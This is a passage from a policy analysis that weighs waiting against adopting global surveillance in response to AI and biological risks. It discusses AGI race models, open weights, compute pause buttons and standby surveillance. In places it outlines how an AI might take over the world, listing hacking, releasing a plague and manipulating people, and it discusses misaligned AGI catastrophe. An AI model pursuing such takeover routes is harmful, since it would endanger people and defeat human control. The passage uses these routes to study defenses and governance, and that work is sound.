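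Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has trained dozens of activists to use AI. His evidence is his own experience with these activists, and he concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the agents the activists need. He also argues that open weights move power from corporations to the public. If he is right, open weights reduce the danger that waiting ends in centralized control nobody chose, because such control would be easy to establish in a society where two or three companies hold all the capable AI.

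Openness might even raise φ, since people with private tools are better placed to organize against a surveillance system while it is incomplete. It would help much less once something like the High-tech Panopticon was complete, since the cameras would still see the screen of anyone running a model privately.

The case for restriction starts from the fact that a developer who withholds a model's weights can publish them later but cannot take them back once they are published. Withholding has quasi-option value, in Arrow and Fisher's sense, as long as people may learn something about the risks in the meantime and no other developer releases an equivalent model first. AISI makes a related point, describing the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of what will soon be available without protections.

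The risks seem to have become less theoretical. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after "Black October," a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. He wrote that this was when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize, though he thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working. These events are evidence about AI in general more than about open weights.

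Both arguments can be right, and then the sizes matter. Let c again be the chance that the wait drifts into surveillance worth 60 that nobody can remove, and suppose that surveillance can become infeasible only if this does not happen. Without catastrophe risk, the value of waiting is then

60 + (1 − c)[20m − q(5 + 20m)].

With m at 0.5, waiting is worth 65 if tight restrictions keep q at zero but make drift 50 percent likely. If openness cuts the chance of drift to 20 percent, it is the better policy as long as it raises q to no more than 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides would need to estimate. Gladstein's argument is about c and AISI's warning is about q, and neither side tries to quantify the other's concern.

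### What this implies for q

The following table gives rough judgments for a wait of several years. They are not measurements.

| Domain | What people cannot take back | What they could still control | Likely q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Physics and basic designs | Enriched uranium, plutonium and large facilities | Low |
| Engineered pathogens | Published research, and samples that multiply | DNA orders, some equipment, and access to practical training | Uncertain, and rising as AI replaces skill |
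| Software attacks | Downloaded models and published methods | Very little, since ordinary computers are enough | High |
| The most capable AI | Weights and training methods, once they leak | Large data centers, until smaller models catch up | Low at first, then rising quickly |

A high q is not always a reason to hurry. Losing the option of surveillance matters in the base example because decentralized defense is worth only 10 if offense dominates. If software attacks did expensive damage but never came close to devastating civilization, decentralized defense might be worth 60 or more even if offense dominated. Surveillance would then never be the better choice for that domain, so a civilization would lose nothing by losing the option.

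Pathogens are the hardest case because the harm could be catastrophic and q is neither clearly low nor clearly high. In biology, q also depends on the other domains. Each release of a more capable AI model could lower the skill needed to make a dangerous pathogen, so openness in AI can raise q in biology even if nobody publishes a new biological result. The remaining obstacles would then be physical, such as obtaining DNA and equipment, and q would depend mainly on how long they are available only from suppliers that somebody can monitor.

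## Who holds the option to wait?

Arrow and Fisher's planner controls the land, so nobody else can build on it while the planner waits, and the same planner makes the later decision. A civilization choosing between global surveillance and decentralized defense may have neither advantage. Any of several governments or companies could take an irreversible step while the others wait. The people who decide later may also have different aims from those who waited, or less power to act on what they have learned.

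### When a rival can move first

Only the owner of a financial option can decide when to use it. But investment opportunities, as *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) points out, are usually open to competitors as well, so a firm that waits may lose its chance.

In Dixit and Pindyck's widget factory example, a firm that builds at once makes 600 on average, and a firm that first waits to learn the price makes 773. Suppose two firms want to build the factory, but the government will license only one. If they apply at the same time, a coin toss decides which firm gets the license. If both wait, each has an even chance of getting a license worth 773, so each can expect about 386. If only one applies now, it can expect 600 and the other gets nothing. If both apply now, each can expect 300. Applying now pays better whatever the other firm does, so both apply and expect 300 instead of 386, even though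 both know that waiting would lead to a better decision.

*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) analyzes such contests in general by comparing the value to a firm of investing first, second, or at the same time as its rival. Uncertainty makes both firms want to wait, but the fear of losing out sometimes makes delay impossible. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) describes an extreme case in which firms invest so aggressively that the net present value of any investment falls to zero.

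Competition does not always make people hurry. Helen Weeds found in 2002 that rivals may all hold back if uncertainty is great enough. When it is better to go second, each side wants the other to move first, so both may wait too long. Defenses against catastrophe could have this problem. A country that develops a vaccine against a whole family of viruses also protects countries that paid nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Rivals might therefore rush to build dangerous technology but delay building protection against it.

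### The suicide region

Tan argues that a shared danger, however large, would not slow a race down. In his model, which he revised in May 2026 under the title *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work.

Write V for the value of AGI, I for the cost of deploying it, and π for the chance that it is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend. If it is not aligned, a catastrophe costs each state D. More time for safety research raises π. Tan expects the first state to gain lasting dominance, so the second gets little or none of V. If it gets none, the expected payoffs are:

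- **Launching first:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Letting the rival launch first:** −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels when a state compares them, so launching first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. But a state can expect to gain from launching only if πV exceeds I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, because a state there launches even though it expects to lose.

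Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 200. Launching first is better than following if V is above 12.5, but it brings an expected gain only if V is above 62.5. If V is 40, a state expects to lose 18 by launching first and 40 by letting its rival do so. If D is 1,000 instead, the expected losses are 178 and 200. The advantage of launching first is 22 in both cases, so a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race. It also widens the suicide region, whose upper end rises from 62.5 to 262.5. With D at 200, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 112.5.

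Tan contrasts his AGI race, in which holding back protects nobody, with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid nuclear war, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger the reason to refrain.

The cost of catastrophe no longer cancels if a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. This gives the state an extra reason to launch first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a state puts its own chance of alignment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the premium is 0.1 × D, or 20 in the example. That exceeds the cost of launching, so the state would launch even if AGI had no economic value. Although at most one state can be right, both may believe their own AI is safer.

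The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption about what happens if a state holds back. In his payoff for the second state, the rival is certain to launch, with the same chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that the rival launches with probability r, and that otherwise nothing happens. The expected loss from holding back is then r(1 − π)D. With V at 40, holding back is better if r is below 45 percent when D is 200, or below 89 percent when D is 1,000, so a worse catastrophe is now a reason for restraint.

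Time has a similar effect. With D at 1,000, if holding back gave the rival time to raise π from 0.8 to 0.9, a state would expect to lose 100 by following and 178 by launching first.

Tan discusses a 2025 RAND paper in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon find, unlike him, that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan explains that they model the period before a race, when each side can still choose to cooperate, while he takes the rival's acceleration as given. His result therefore describes a race in which trust has already failed, and doesn't show that trust is impossible. He also leaves it to future research to value the option to wait, so his model can't be used to estimate how much of that value competition destroys.

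Tan expects a warning shot (a limited AI disaster) to change little by itself, though some people hope it would frighten governments into cooperating. Both states might raise their estimates of D, but D does not affect the comparison, and a state that trusts only its own safety work would hurry even more. He allows that a severe enough shock might lead governments to change the payoffs.

A warning could also work in ways that Tan does not emphasize. If it showed that AI was less likely to be aligned than both states had thought, launching first would become less attractive. In the example, a fall in π from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the value at which launching first becomes worthwhile from 12.5 to 25. A disaster might also convince each state that the other would now hold back, a possibility that the model excludes.

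Tan's first remedy is a liability that falls only on whoever launches. A developer would deposit money in advance, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they launched without independent safety certification. He calculates that a liability of 2D would make the developer as cautious as a planner who counts both sides' losses. He accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

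The deposit may not have to be so large. In Tan's equation, the developer loses the deposit only if the AI is misaligned, but in his description it loses the deposit for any uncertified launch. If every uncertified launch forfeits the deposit, 2(1 − π)D is enough, which is 80 in the example instead of 400. Enforcement is the more serious problem, because no authority can demand a deposit from the United States or China the way a government can from a company.

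Tan also proposes sharing the gains from AGI. In the example, the second state would need a guaranteed 44 percent of the value before the competing states became as cautious as the planner. But if the winner dominates everyone else, as he assumes, the loser cannot make the winner keep its promise.

### Racing to control surveillance

Global surveillance could start its own race, since whoever builds it may also use it to rule. Suppose two states face the choice in the base example and are sure to learn the balance if both wait. Surveillance is worth 60 to a state that controls it and 20 to a state that lives under its rival's control. If both race to build it, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one state's expected payoffs in this example, which is illustrative and not taken from a published model.

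| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 20 |
| Race | 60 | 40 |

A state that is sure its rival will wait should wait too, because 80 is more than 60. Both states can therefore end up waiting, unlike in the factory license example. But a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to race.

That limit is lower if the states might learn nothing by waiting. Suppose that if both wait and the balance is still unknown, they build surveillance together, which is worth 60 to each. With an even chance of learning, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than 33 percent likely to do so. With a 10 percent chance, the limit is only 9 percent, so waiting requires much more trust.

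### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Such talks might eventually build this kind of trust.

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the AI channel, or what each side would tell the other. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump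 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

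Competition continued alongside the talks. In the same interview, Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

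These restrictions could make the race safer or more dangerous. Tan thinks a leader has room to put safety first if it knows its rival is far behind. But he also warns that a state may launch something unsafe in self-defense if it sees its rival about to succeed, and a state that has fallen behind has more reason to fear that its rival will succeed first.

Neither country has agreed to slow its AI development or put off any irreversible step, so the two are not yet waiting jointly. The incident channel could still help, because a government that can ask its rival about a suspicious event may be slower to assume that the rival has already acted. The understanding about military decisions is less reassuring, because neither side has said how the other could check it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

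### Ten actors and one release

A firm agreement between two governments would still leave many other actors free to spread dangerous capabilities. If ten laboratories or companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of releasing such a capability during the wait, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10).

If a release would make surveillance infeasible, q is 0.4. Waiting is then worth 64, assuming an even chance of learning the balance and no risk of catastrophe. It would be worth about 69 if only one actor could release the capability. With 22 actors, q is about 0.68, and waiting is worse than adopting surveillance at once. To keep the total risk at 5 percent, each of ten actors would have to cut its own risk to about half a percent.

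These figures assume the actors decide independently. If all ten relied on the same evidence and always made the same choice, the risk would stay at 5 percent. Sharing information can therefore reduce q without making anyone more cautious on average, although it would help little if everyone made the same mistake.

A person with good intentions can still make a harmful release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want to serve the common good but differ in their errors about whether an action would serve it. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In their model, each person's estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single person will mistakenly act about 16 percent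 of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about half, and with ten it is 82 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake, but one group was able to override everyone else's decision to keep the secret.

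The curse also affects agreements that a single participant can block, such as United Nations Security Council resolutions. If global surveillance needs the consent of ten states, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is again 40 percent. Having many independent actors therefore makes proliferation more likely and agreement on a response harder.

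Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They might discuss the evidence first, hold a vote, or require a larger expected benefit as the number of possible actors grows. Their best precedent is from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The joint wait succeeded, but it lasted less than a year and involved researchers who could easily identify one another. Companies and states in an AI race have more to gain by breaking such an agreement.

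One objection is that mavericks have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a historical test might not favor their principle, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession.

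The historical record is weak evidence either way about the spread of catastrophic weapons, because almost every act in it had consequences that people survived and could study. A norm against releasing such weapons also need not discourage political dissent. If it did, it would discourage leaks like Snowden's, which would make a surveillance system harder to reform.

### Will later generations choose well?

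The case for waiting assumes that whoever learns the balance will make the right choice. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several writers' doubts about a similar assumption, that later generations can decide whether humanity should continue. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm in the future comes from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. Lukas Gloor adds that if thoughtful altruists do end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes, so the option to correct course would be available mainly to people who have little need for it.

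Gloor does not dismiss option value entirely, since some risks would remain even after long reflection and later generations might discover something that changes their priorities. A reader commenting on the essay also objects to its title, because an argument about preventing extinction does not show that keeping options open fails in general. For a security order, the competence of today's officials and institutions is a reasonable guide over a three-year wait, when many of them will probably still be there, but a very poor guide over fifty years.

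The objection applies to both orders. If offense dominates, the people who inherit a plural world have to build surveillance. If defense dominates, the people who inherit a surveillance system have to dismantle it. Let a be the chance that a civilization that waited manages to build surveillance when it needs to, and assume that it never builds it unnecessarily. With certain learning and no risk of catastrophe, the values in the base example are:

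- **Waiting:** 55 + 25a
- **Adopting surveillance now:** 60 + 20φ

Waiting is better only if a, the chance that a civilization that waits corrects its mistake, is greater than 0.2 + 0.8φ, where φ is the chance of dismantling surveillance once it is built. If surveillance is permanent, a has to be above 20 percent, and if the chance of dismantling it is 25 percent, a has to be above 40 percent. Whenever φ is below 100 percent, a civilization that waits has to be better at correcting its mistake than one that builds surveillance early. If φ is 100 percent, waiting can at best match building early, and only if a is also 100 percent.

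A plural world would probably be better at finding out what to do. Its scientists can disagree with their governments, and countries can try different defenses and compare the results. It would be worse at acting on what it learned, because building global surveillance requires either broad agreement or one state powerful enough to impose it. The people in charge would also have to keep working together while dangerous capabilities spread.

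A global surveillance authority could act much faster, since it would not have to persuade rival states. But it would have less evidence about ordinary defenses, and its leaders might refuse to give up their power.

On balance, a plural world seems likely to make wiser choices later than a surveillance order would, but to be less able to carry them out. This favors waiting if a few states can still prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, because only those states would need to agree. The case for waiting is much weaker once many independent actors have those capabilities, because good judgment is then of little use without a way to act on it together.

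## Partial commitments that keep both choices open

A civilization that waits can also improve its odds by funding research that reveals the offense-defense balance sooner, or security that slows the spread of dangerous capabilities. The formula for the value of waiting gives an upper limit on how much such measures are worth.

### What better odds are worth

With no risk of catastrophe, waiting in the base example is worth

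60 + 20m − q(5 + 20m),

where m is the chance of learning the balance during the wait and q is the chance that surveillance becomes infeasible. At m = 0.5 and q = 0.3, this is 65.5.

Raising m by 0.1 adds 2 if surveillance is still feasible afterward. The chance of that is 70 percent, so the expected gain is 1.4. Lowering q by 0.1 adds 0.1 × (5 + 20m), or 1.5. The two improvements are worth nearly the same, so a civilization that can make only one should choose whichever takes fewer resources.

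If m is 0.9, the same cut in q adds 2.3. Slowing the spread is worth more to a civilization that learns quickly, because it is more likely to find out whether it needs the option it has protected. If the civilization will learn nothing, cutting q to zero only raises the value of waiting to 60, which equals the value of adopting surveillance at the start.

Each percentage point cut from h, the chance of a catastrophe during the wait, adds about 0.7, so cutting h by a little over two points adds as much as cutting q by ten.

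### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock apply this kind of thinking to AI policy. Their argument for "radical optionality" has four assumptions:

- AI could bring a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology this important to national security will need some government oversight.
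- Governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The fourth assumption is the reason to start early. If governments could build expertise in a week, they could wait until they needed it.

Most of the proposed measures would raise m. Companies would report safety tests and security measures to the government and publish less sensitive information. Independent auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans, and employees could report serious dangers without being fired. Winter and Bullock think the burden would be small. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want governments to test models themselves and hire more experts than they currently need, perhaps including a reserve corps for emergencies.

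Better security for model weights would lower q, since a government cannot control how people use a system that a rival has already stolen. Flexible legal definitions would make it easier to act on new information. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because changing a statute takes too long.

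These measures would mainly reveal what AI models can do, which is only part of the offense-defense balance. A government could know exactly how much a model helps someone design a pathogen and still not know whether air filters and vaccines would contain the resulting outbreak.

Winter and Bullock's approach is "radical" because they think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on keeping options open. They reason that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the measure a thousand times over.

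The base example supports partial commitments on financial grounds. Raising m by 0.1 adds 1.4 to the value of waiting, which is over 2 percent of the value of a civilization under surveillance. Even a 5 percent chance of that gain would be worth about a thousandth of that civilization's value, far more than any testing agency costs. But the benefits are limited, since even guaranteed learning would add only 7 to the value of waiting, and skilled people and political support run out sooner than money does. The same reasoning could justify almost unlimited spending on surveillance equipment, whose main drawback is not financial.

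Winter and Bullock say their strategy suits people with opposite views of where AI should go. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the American government to take over AI development in an emergency project. If he is right, good information and experienced staff will help officials manage it better. Buterin wants to avoid that kind of centralization, and a government with other options is less likely to resort to it. Bullock (2026) adds that the strategy is compatible with liability law and private regulators.

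This claim is plausible for testing and reporting, which are useful whichever option a government later chooses. It is less convincing for preparation as a whole, because the same staff and legal powers might make an emergency takeover easier to start as well as to run.

### A pause button for computing

In *d/acc*, Buterin considers what to do if AI is dangerous and may arrive within about five years. He would start with legal liability. If he became convinced liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

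One version would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. Each signature would authorize every device or none, so the bodies could not shut down one country's machines while letting another's run. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of fetching a weekly signature to discourage extending the scheme to laptops.

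Unlike an immediate halt, the button to cut computing power takes little from developers until somebody presses it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, released by Bernie Sanders's Senate office in March 2026, presented a bill to pause AI development. Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*, reports that Buterin disagreed with Sanders's call to stop data centers and preferred the ability to cut computing power later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes blocking only training runs above an agreed safety threshold. This approach depends on political will, international cooperation, and technical safeguards maturing in time.

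A pause is worth more if people keep learning during it. In the earlier year-by-year example, a six-year wait was worth 63.6. If a pause removed the risks of catastrophe and of losing surveillance for two of those years, and learning continued at the same rate, the value would rise to 65.4. If learning stopped during the pause, the value would be 63.4, the same as for a four-year wait without a pause, because the civilization would reach the same position two years later.

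A pause would probably stop some learning, because researchers cannot study models that nobody has trained. Other work could continue, including research on existing models and tests of air filters. Buterin's main reason for a pause is to allow time for such preparation, which could be valuable even if nobody learned anything new about the balance.

The signature rule makes stopping easier than continuing. If each of the three bodies independently has a 0.1 percent chance of failing to sign in a given week, the chance of at least one unplanned stop in a year is about 14 percent. Any one body could also prolong a pause that the other two wanted to end. Requiring only two signatures would make unplanned stops very rare, but no single body could then stop the machines in an emergency.

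Coinlive quotes a critic who called the idea naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it was daunting, but replied that almost all proposals for dealing with strong AI are difficult. Building the control into chips would at least let governments settle the hardest questions before a crisis, though it would not make them agree. Hardware that companies had already installed without the special chip would keep running.

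Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. A pause might therefore keep q low for a year or two, but the civilization would have to use that time well.

### Surveillance that nobody switches on

The standby surveillance system Bostrom suggests would deal with the problem of short warnings, because officials could start monitoring everyone within hours. It lowers q in the formula, at least for dangers that full surveillance could still stop after they had spread.

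The risk is that somebody switches the system on permanently when nobody needs it. Suppose a standby system cuts q from 0.3 to 0.1, which raises the value of waiting from 65.5 to 68.5. If unnecessary surveillance is worth 60, as in the base example, the system is worth building as long as the chance of such a takeover is below about 35 percent. If the result is a tyranny worth only 20, the limit falls to about 6 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the case for a standby system depends much more on who might capture it than on what it costs to build.

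Bostrom proposes structured transparency as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea as an alternative to treating privacy and access to information as a simple trade-off.

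*Security without Dystopia* describes how such a system might detect bombs or bioterrorism. AI would search a large body of data inside a secure boundary, but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about a particular case. With strong evidence, they could get more information, much as they would with a subpoena. Old records could be sealed, and overseers could withdraw access after an abuse.

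Parts of this already exist. Census offices limit the questions that researchers can ask of personal data, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of each other's missile sites under agreed limits. But those inspections covered a few military facilities in two countries, and either country could withdraw. *Security without Dystopia* acknowledges that larger systems would be more complex, have more ways to fail, and need more people's trust.

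The limit on questions could allow targeted investigations while making mass surveillance impossible. If an agency may examine 10,000 people a year in a country of 50 million, it can look at only one person in 5,000 each year. Whoever can change the limit can remove this protection, so its security depends on the process for changing the limit.

Splitting permission among several keyholders would help if they were independent. Suppose the system needs five keys, and a would-be tyrant has a 20 percent chance of capturing each keyholder. If the captures are independent, the chance of capturing all five is about 0.03 percent. If one government appoints all five, that chance could be close to 20 percent. Under a world government, it may be hard to find five keyholders whom the same rulers cannot replace.

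Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to a surveillance system that is effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, though he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Cryptography can prevent an official from reading data without permission, but a ruler could still order engineers to build a second system without the restrictions, using the cameras already in place.

### Defenses that help under either order

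Bostrom suggests that people trying to protect civilization might begin with partial measures. Many of these, such as better air filters, outbreak detection and stronger public health services, require little or no monitoring of the public. Others involve monitoring a small number of specialists. For example, companies could make DNA to order at a few closely monitored facilities, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

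Buterin supports many of the same technologies for different reasons. He lists ways an AI might take over the world, including hacking computers, releasing a plague and manipulating people. Each has a corresponding defense that would also protect against human attackers. He would encourage some of this work by making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or data center would then have a strong reason to repair its software before an attack.

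These investments change payoffs as well as the chances of learning and spread. In the base example, decentralized defense is worth 10 if offense dominates. If stockpiled masks and better filters raised that to 20, waiting would be worth 67 instead of 65.5, the same gain as from cutting q by 0.1.

Making a defense-dominant world more likely is worth much more than raising m by the same amount. If investment raises the probability of such a world from 0.5 to 0.6, the value of waiting rises from 65.5 to 71. This gain of 5.5 is almost four times the gain from raising m by 0.1. The two increases don't require the same investment, and nobody knows how much investment would change the long-run balance. Even so, a civilization should be careful not to spend so much on predicting the balance that it neglects to improve it.

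Most of this protection would still be useful under global surveillance. Filters would limit the damage if the surveillance system missed an attacker, and secure software would protect that system. A civilization that later chose surveillance would have wasted some of the money, but it would have lost very little freedom to choose.

### How an option can tilt the choice

A measure meant to keep both options open can make one of them more likely. Equipment for monitoring people makes centralization easier, and officials who run it may find reasons to use it. The people who most want an off switch for AI development may also intend to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that even people who doubt the risk of losing control of AI should want an off switch, but its own preferred outcome is a global halt that could last for decades.

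Winter and Bullock describe this worry as the risk that regulators who are given a new tool will see reasons to use it everywhere. They admit they cannot rule out abuse, but think deliberately keeping regulators ignorant would be short-sighted. They propose oversight by elected officials and measures that are hard to misuse. Being good at testing models, for example, gives an agency little power over citizens. They left expanded emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use those powers against its opponents.

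The second part of this answer is better than the first. White House oversight is little protection if the president is abusing the power. A reader replying to Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an expert regulator outside political control. Winter and Bullock also suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This might help against an official who breaks the law, unless that official can change the law to make the orders legal.

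They also argue that a lack of preparation biases the choice, because a government surprised by a dangerous system may seize control of the whole industry if it has no smaller response ready. This resembles Bostrom's argument for building surveillance in calm times, but it is easier to accept for testing agencies, which would be much less useful to a tyrant than surveillance.

Delay can favor whoever is ahead. If the United States and China both lost 95 percent of their AI computing power, the United States would still have about seven times as much as China, by Epoch AI's count. It would also keep its trained models and experts. A country that is behind might therefore refuse to sign an equal pause because it would see the pause as making its disadvantage permanent.

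Buterin replies that limiting everyone equally is still better than letting one side win and dictate terms. He criticizes Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits, because it could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization. The all-or-nothing signature would prevent the leader from exempting its own military, but it would not remove the leader's existing advantage. A lagging country might therefore want a share of the benefits or access to safety research in return for agreeing.

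A slowdown could also aim to reduce the leader's advantage. Rodriguez and Cox present Plan A, a proposal to slow AI development, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Even under this plan, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. People who had lost their economic importance might find it harder to resist a central authority, so a slowdown meant to preserve choices could still remove some.

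### Testing a partial commitment

One test of a partial commitment is whether either order would still be worth choosing afterward. In the base example, a civilization that learns that offense dominates gains 50 by moving from decentralized defense to surveillance, and one that learns that defense dominates gains 40 by staying out of surveillance. The commitment does not keep an option open in practice if the loss from removing what it leaves behind exceeds the corresponding gain.

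Whoever has the power to decide must also find the cost acceptable. Citizens might be willing to pay to remove a monitoring system while the officials who control it gain by keeping it. The table applies the test to the main proposals, and the judgments in it are this report's own.

| Measure | Main effect | Is surveillance still reachable? | Is decentralized defense still reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
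| Reporting rules and model testing | Raises m | Yes | Yes |
| Security for model weights | Lowers q | Yes | Yes, though a few companies hold more power in the meantime |
| Pause button for industrial chips | Lowers q and h for a year or two | Yes | Yes, if the signers stay independent and the pause can end |
| Standby surveillance | Lowers q | Yes, at very little extra cost | Doubtful, unless outsiders can dismantle it |
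| Filters, vaccines and secure software | Improves the odds and limits the damage | Yes, though fewer people may want it | Yes, at a lower cost |

Of the partial commitments, standby surveillance comes closest to failing to keep both choices open. It makes global surveillance available within hours, but leaves decentralized defense dependent on the restraint of the people who control the system. Structured transparency could reduce that dependence, but only if those people could not rewrite its rules.

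The default when nobody acts also matters. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas society needs a compelling reason to lift a moratorium. For dangerous AI development, Ord's default keeps more options open, since society can resume the work later but may be unable to recall a system it has released. The opposite default is safer for monitoring powers, which should expire unless people outside the agency that uses them renew them. The equipment should stop working when the powers expire.
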